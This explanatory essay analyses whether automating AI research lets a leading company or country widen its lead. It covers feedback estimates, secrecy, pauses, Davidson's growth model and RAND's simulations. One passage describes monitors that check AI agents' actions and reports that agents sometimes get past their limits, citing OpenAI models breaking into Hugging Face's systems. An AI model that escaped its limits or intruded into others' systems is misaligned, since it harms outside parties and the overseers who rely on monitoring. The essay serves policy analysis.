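Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain to estimate how strong the feedback is. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, doubling the efficiency of a model's software adds about 4.5 points to its score. With returns of 1, progress sustains itself only if those points roughly double research productivity, which is a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. If researchers became four times as productive over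 those 16 points, each point added 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required them to become more than nine times as productive.

The feedback is therefore "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is strengthening. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, each point would have added only about 4%.

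But the threshold is uncertain too. Ho has estimated that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, if one counts every stage of development. If research effort still tripled each year, the returns would be about 2, and 7% a point would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation also leaves out the extra chips that a company can buy with the money its better models earn, a loop that RAND's simulations extend to whole economies.

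Forecasters disagree as well. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing, which combines more chips with better software, would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

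A single speed-up can widen a leader's gap even if the acceleration does not sustain itself. In the first example, the gap grew from four months to sixteen, measured at the old pace of progress. How much the gap grows depends on how long only the leader has the speed-up. The companies' productivity figures do not show this growth, because none of them compares a leader with its followers.

### When the researchers are AIs

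Followers today get much of their knowledge from people who change employers and talk to friends. AI systems that do research don't do either unless somebody lets them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A company that small would have far fewer people who could leak its methods.

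A company with a head start could also watch its AI agents more closely than employers watch people. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The company says an automatic monitor checks each action before an agent takes it, and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks, and passes about 50 to people.

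On the other hand, people would see very little of that work, so they might not notice if an agent sent something out. Agents sometimes get past their limits. OpenAI found in 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another company. A spy who stole a research AI would get the equivalent of a whole research staff, rather than the knowledge of one bribed researcher.

A follower whose AI is nearly as good as the leader's could rediscover the leader's ideas soon after the leader finds them, even if nothing leaks. Christiano expected equally able searchers to find equally good plans, and two AIs with similar training may search more alike than two teams of people would.

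Automating AI research would probably reduce the steady flow of knowledge between companies and make a single theft more damaging. A leader might then keep its lead for a long time and lose it in a day. Secrecy would also prevent governments and the public from knowing about the lead and responding to it.

### A lead as time to be careful

A human-centred owner might want a lead so that it can slow down without losing its place. Suppose the leader is ahead by sixteen months of work at the old pace, and both companies now work four times as fast. The leader could stop improving its models for four months before the follower caught up, or work at half its current speed for eight.

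During a four-month stop, the leader's AIs could work on safety instead. If they also sped up that research fourfold, the leader could do sixteen months' worth at the old pace. But a parliament writing a law would still have only four months. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic spent about 6% of its AI research computing on safety work, so it could increase that work several times over by moving chips from one to the other. (According to IT之家, Anthropic itself says that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the share of computing does not directly measure its overall effort on safety.)

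A cautious owner can't safely use its whole lead to pause, because the follower may be closer than it appears or may steal the leader's work during the pause. If the follower is less careful, a leader that pauses for the full four months also gives up its chance to influence what happens next.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic then changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing while nearly tied would mostly let somebody else go first. But recent leads have typically lasted only weeks, so a company that waits for a significant one may never pause. Each company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

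Companies sometimes pause without a long lead. OpenAI stopped some of its training after discovering the attack on Hugging Face and did not wait for competitors to do the same, but it was responding to a particular failure.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mutually verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development worldwide. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports the replies in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said they should rely on independent evaluators. President Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

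A shared slowdown would affect leaders and followers differently. If both companies in the example halved their pace, the leader would still be ahead by sixteen months of progress at the old pace, and the follower would need eight months to cover that distance instead of four. Followers could reasonably suspect that the leader wanted to preserve its position, as Stalin suspected of the United States when it proposed the Baruch Plan. If everyone agreed instead to stop at a certain level of capability, the followers would catch up while the leader waited, so the leader would have a reason to refuse.

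Either agreement would require outsiders to see how fast each company was moving, including on unreleased work. Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several other organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees' access. A competitor in another country would probably want to choose its own evaluators.

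## Models in which one country outgrows the rest

A country that leads in AI could use its AIs across its whole economy, to build factories and robots as well as better software. Two studies examine whether it could then produce nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought starts from a simple equation for growth. Tobias Sytsma's February 2026 study for RAND simulates a leader and a follower thousands of times.

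### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks this could end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do any work people do. A country cannot spend its output on quickly making more workers, but it could spend it on making more AIs and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. His equation for this is

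Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k measures how strongly size feeds growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its output. Suppose country A starts with an output of 1, country B starts with 0.8, and k is 0.05. A then begins by growing 5% a year and B by growing 4%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's output divided by B's |
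|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 |

If both had grown by the same percentage every year, the ratio would still be 1.25 in year 19. B makes no mistakes in this example, since it follows the same rule as A and reaches every size exactly five years later, so its output is 20 in year 24. The ratio grows because five years of growth multiplies output by far more near year 19 than at the start.

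If A is a human-centred owner, it can divert some resources to other purposes without losing its lead. If this lowers its k from 0.05 to 0.04, both countries grow at the same speed and the ratio stays at 1.25. If A diverts any more, B eventually overtakes it.

The equation gives A infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe growth until something limits it. The size of the eventual gap depends on how fast growth gets before then. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its follower's, which is a 14-year lead at today's growth of 3% a year. If the lead stays at 14 years and output later doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times larger. He thinks economies might eventually double in weeks. But he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, and if they are right, the argument fails.

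### Why the leader needs half of the world's output

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while everyone else carried on, the others would together have a larger economy and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

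He thinks the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise to 72%. The same gain would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with less than a tenth of world output.

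An alliance could pass half of the world's output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% of world output, but would fall below half without Australia. In his equation, that thin majority puts the bloc only eight months ahead if both sides start out growing at about 3% a year. The bloc would not hold 99% of the total until output was doubling about every five weeks.

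No country makes everything it needs, so the leader could not stop trading without losing output. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months. He thinks a leader would more likely separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to win a trade deal that left it on course to outgrow everyone else.

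The weak point here is the assumption that the losses would be even. A leader without ASML's lithography machines, for instance, would lose the supply of new AI chips that its growth depended on. An AGI might copy the machines much faster than China has managed so far, but nobody knows how much faster.

### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States during their catch-up periods because they could adopt technology developed elsewhere. To stay ahead, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both gain, but German engineers can take the robot apart and copy it. The copying lowers America's future share of world output but costs the seller nothing, so only the government has a reason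 to prevent the sale.

The pressure to sell AI abroad would be strong, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI that can plan and design is most valuable when combined with them. Davidson expects American AIs to direct German workers in German factories, which would build robots that build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for this business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

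He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He describes two ways this might happen. The more likely one is that the United States and its allies extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is that a small group seizes power, uses obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and forbids any trade that would help others catch up. Without such an effort, he expects a lot of diffusion, though he says he is less sure about this than about any other part of the essay.

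An alliance that outgrew everyone else could later split, with one part outgrowing the other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country faces less risk because its government can stop a faction from breaking away. The objection is strongest against an alliance, the case he considers most likely, because allies would have to trust one another's future governments.

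### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers a company that automates AI research first and uses its lead to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for helpful regulation or sabotaging competitors. It would then control almost all of the world's capacity for mental work, but it would still need physical capital, such as factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital.

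The company could not buy that much capital, so it would have to build machines that build more machines before a competitor matched its AI. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left to do this.

| Time the capital takes to double | What $1 trillion becomes in nine months |
|---|---|
| One year | $1.7 trillion |
| Two months | $23 trillion |
| One month | $512 trillion |

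Davidson originally guessed a doubling time of one year and, on that basis, bet against the company. He later thought its chances were better, because it could first let its AIs improve their own software and then start building with much better AI. A commenter added that there would also be nine doublings in nine months if the doubling time started at 2.4 months and halved after every three doublings.

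Davidson still considers the outcome unlikely. A company could coordinate better than a country and refuse deals that gave its technology away. But its government would have strong reasons to step in as the company became an industrial power that could also make weapons.

### How fast followers could copy

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overrates diffusion because people would still copy at a human pace, an argument he had already made about leaks and spies. If one country's progress ran a hundred times faster than normal, any copy would be obsolete by the time it appeared. Davidson replied that if AI designs new products a hundred times faster, it should also speed up copying, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor.

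Kokotajlo was picturing followers with no comparable AI, while Davidson assumed that Europe would rent American AI or use Chinese AI that was a few months older. Kokotajlo answered that in the middle of such an acceleration, a six-month gap could be enormous, perhaps a hundredfold difference in research speed. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow. But he argued that followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's once software improvements ran out, and that they could still catch up if building a robot industry took many more years.

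*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a leader–follower model to reduce much of this dispute to one number, the fraction of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the leader's own research adds 2 points a month more than the follower's, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 points, where the two effects cancel. If research on both sides becomes ten times faster and diffusion stays at 10%, the gap widens to 200 points. If diffusion also becomes ten times faster, the gap stays at 20. Kokotajlo expects something like the first result when followers lack good AI, and Davidson expects something like the second when they have it.

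They also disagreed about companies the leader would need. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and wait six months to deal with the second. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, or outbid it for its suppliers' output and build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson answered that ASML built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, and keeps its secrets offline and in people's heads. ASML's mirrors are slow to make, which supports Davidson's argument.

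Kokotajlo also argued that the leader would interfere with its followers. An AI company with a few months' lead could use that time to sabotage its competitors, or to persuade its government to merge their chips into a single project under its control. Davidson said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might stop everyone else for years. This changes the argument, because a leader that wins this way has not outgrown its competitors peacefully.

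### Sytsma's model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma examined when an early lead fades and when it grows into a decisive economic advantage, one that the follower cannot reverse through its own policies. RAND applies the term to income, and a leader with such an advantage may not be able to coerce anyone or keep its position forever.

The model has two blocs and follows three gaps between them:

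- x, the gap in technology, meaning how good each bloc's AI is
- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how much of its work each bloc has AI do
- h, the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and the energy to run them.

The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 five times and 4.6 a hundred times. They change each year according to three equations:

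- change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)
- change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if positive)
- change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly, y equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is short. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. In words, technology improves with use, better technology encourages more use, a shortage of hardware limits use, and extra income pays for more hardware. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else acts on it. With a λx of −0.14, copying and catch-up research halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps build better AI, so the gap widens by itself.

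| Symbol | What it measures | Range that Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in each gap | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Whether a technology gap fades or feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the technology learns from use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
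| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

### Two ways a gap can grow without self-improving AI

Suppose λx is negative and hardware is plentiful. If the technology gap stayed at 1, the deployment gap would settle at ρ/|λz|, where the yearly gain from better technology equals the yearly loss. If the deployment gap then stayed there, the technology gap would settle at β/|λx| times that size. One trip round the loop therefore turns a gap of 1 into βρ/(λxλz), and the gaps grow if this is more than 1. That gives the first condition:

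βρ > λxλz

If both gaps fade at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead dies out. When both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It resembles the way a search engine learns from its users, but across a whole economy.

When hardware is short, deployment can't outrun it, and a different loop takes over. Higher income buys more hardware, which runs more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. The second condition is

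βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The μ appears on the right because hardware raises income directly and so helps to pay for its own replacement, which makes the hardware gap fade more slowly. If λx = −0.15, λh = −0.25 and μ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.03. The left-hand side is 0.025 when β is 0.5, so the lead fades, and 0.035 when β is 0.7, so the lead grows.

In that last case, however, the lead grows by only about 1.4% a year. A leader that was 10% richer would be about 21% richer after half a century. This would still count as a decisive economic advantage in the model, because the test is whether the gap grows, not how fast. Slow investment also makes little difference to the test, because it only delays the gap in income when hardware is plentiful.

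### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with values drawn at random from these ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and half of the runs had fast investment. He counted separately the runs in which the leader became a hundred times richer than the follower. To do that, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If it then put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

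| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | about 21% |
| The lead grows but is less than a hundredfold after 20 years | about 28% |
| The lead reaches a hundredfold | about 51% (2,024 runs) |

In the middle group the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Most people would not call that decisive.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, 80 reached it through the hardware loop, and two through the flywheel. The flywheel is rare because the leader usually runs short of hardware as it deploys more AI, and then the harder second condition applies. With values drawn evenly from Sytsma's ranges, about 86% of combinations with a negative λx satisfy the flywheel's own condition. RAND's summary of the study puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx), with some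 runs taking as little as three, and at 14.5 years without it.

More runs reached a hundredfold gap when the head start was longer. With fast investment, the share rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one, while the share in which the lead faded stayed near 20%. This follows from the equations, in which the λs, β, ρ and μ determine whether a lead grows, and the head start affects only how large it gets in 20 years. If those parameters allow a lead to grow, even a one-week lead would grow without limit, given enough time.

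### When the follower acts

Sytsma then tested two policies that the follower could adopt as soon as the leader became five times richer. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on supply chains and construction. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λx by 0.04. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

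| Policy | Technology | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Not self-reinforcing | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Full-stack denial | Self-reinforcing | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Not self-reinforcing | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| Ecosystem containment | Self-reinforcing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The figures for technology that isn't self-reinforcing rest on only about 80 runs. The poor results in the other rows follow from how Sytsma defined the policies. If λx is 0.25 and other factors are ignored, the gap grows from fivefold to a hundredfold in 4.2 years. Denial at medium strength lowers λx to 0.21, which is still positive, so the same growth takes 5 years. A policy that stopped AI from improving AI would do much better, but Sytsma did not test one.

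RAND concludes that timing matters more than strength, and that weak early action beats strong late action. The simulations support this best for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps when it began early, but only 11.5% when it began at a fivefold gap. The results are less clear for the slower kind of technology. Strong denial worked almost equally well there over a range of early starting points, and tripling the policy's strength at a fivefold gap raised its success from 30% to 93%. A follower facing the slower kind may therefore have time to prepare a strong response.

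The follower would also need the means to restrict the leader's access to chips and supplies. In the simulation it does so when its income per person is a fifth of the leader's. At present, chip restrictions come mainly from the leading country. A follower could restrict the leader's supplies only if it controlled something that the leader couldn't quickly replace, as China does with rare-earth magnets. Even then, the leader could retaliate, which the simulation leaves out.

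### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew every value evenly from its range, and 62.5% of the range for λx is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore had self-reinforcing technology, and roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% did. Anyone who holds a different view of how likely self-reinforcing technology is can combine these two figures:

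| Chance that technology gaps feed themselves | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

RAND says its results are not forecasts. But in its summary, it treats the 40% to 60% of runs that reached a hundredfold gap as a sign that such outcomes need no exceptional assumptions. That holds only if a positive λx is not an exceptional assumption, and current estimates of how strongly AI speeds up AI research are too uncertain to show whether it is.

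The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is doubtful too. Sytsma started from the idea that automating research might make software improve four times as fast. He assumed that half of this matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the gain survives copying. The result measures how much faster the leader's technology would improve, but λx in the equation multiplies the existing gap. The two are the same only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The calculation implies a λx above 0.50 for smaller gaps and below 0.50 for larger ones.

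Diffusion in the model closes the same percentage of the gap each year, however wide the gap is. Large gaps may attract proportionally more copying, because followers have more to gain and more to copy. Sytsma says in a footnote that allowing for this would reduce the number of diverging cases and turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. For example, if λx started at 0.2 and fell by 0.1 for each unit of x, the technology gap would stop growing by itself at x = 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good. *Agreements Have a Clock* also assumes a fixed percentage, so it can't be used to check this point.

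The model also leaves out alliances and third countries. These matter because, as Davidson's argument shows, whether a bloc can outgrow the rest depends on who trades with whom. A follower might make up for slow growth by attracting the leader's customers and suppliers, especially if they feared the leader. The model compares income per person, so a follower with four times the leader's population would have the larger economy even if the leader's people were three times richer.

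Sytsma's other simplifications probably affect the timing more than the conclusion. He assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that an advantage can still become decisive, though extra AI adds less to output while people's work still matters. He also assumes that the AI does what its operators want.

### Rich countries and nuclear weapons

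A country with a hundred times another's income may still be unable to dominate it, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Before 1945 a country's ability to defend itself depended heavily on the size of its economy, but a country that can strike back after a nuclear attack no longer needs a large economy to do so.

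Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. He replied that an economic lead that large would bring a technological lead, which at some point would probably let the leader destroy or block its opponents' weapons. A nuclear-armed follower would have a strong reason to act before then, while its threats still worked. Neither Davidson's equation nor Sytsma's simulation includes that possibility.
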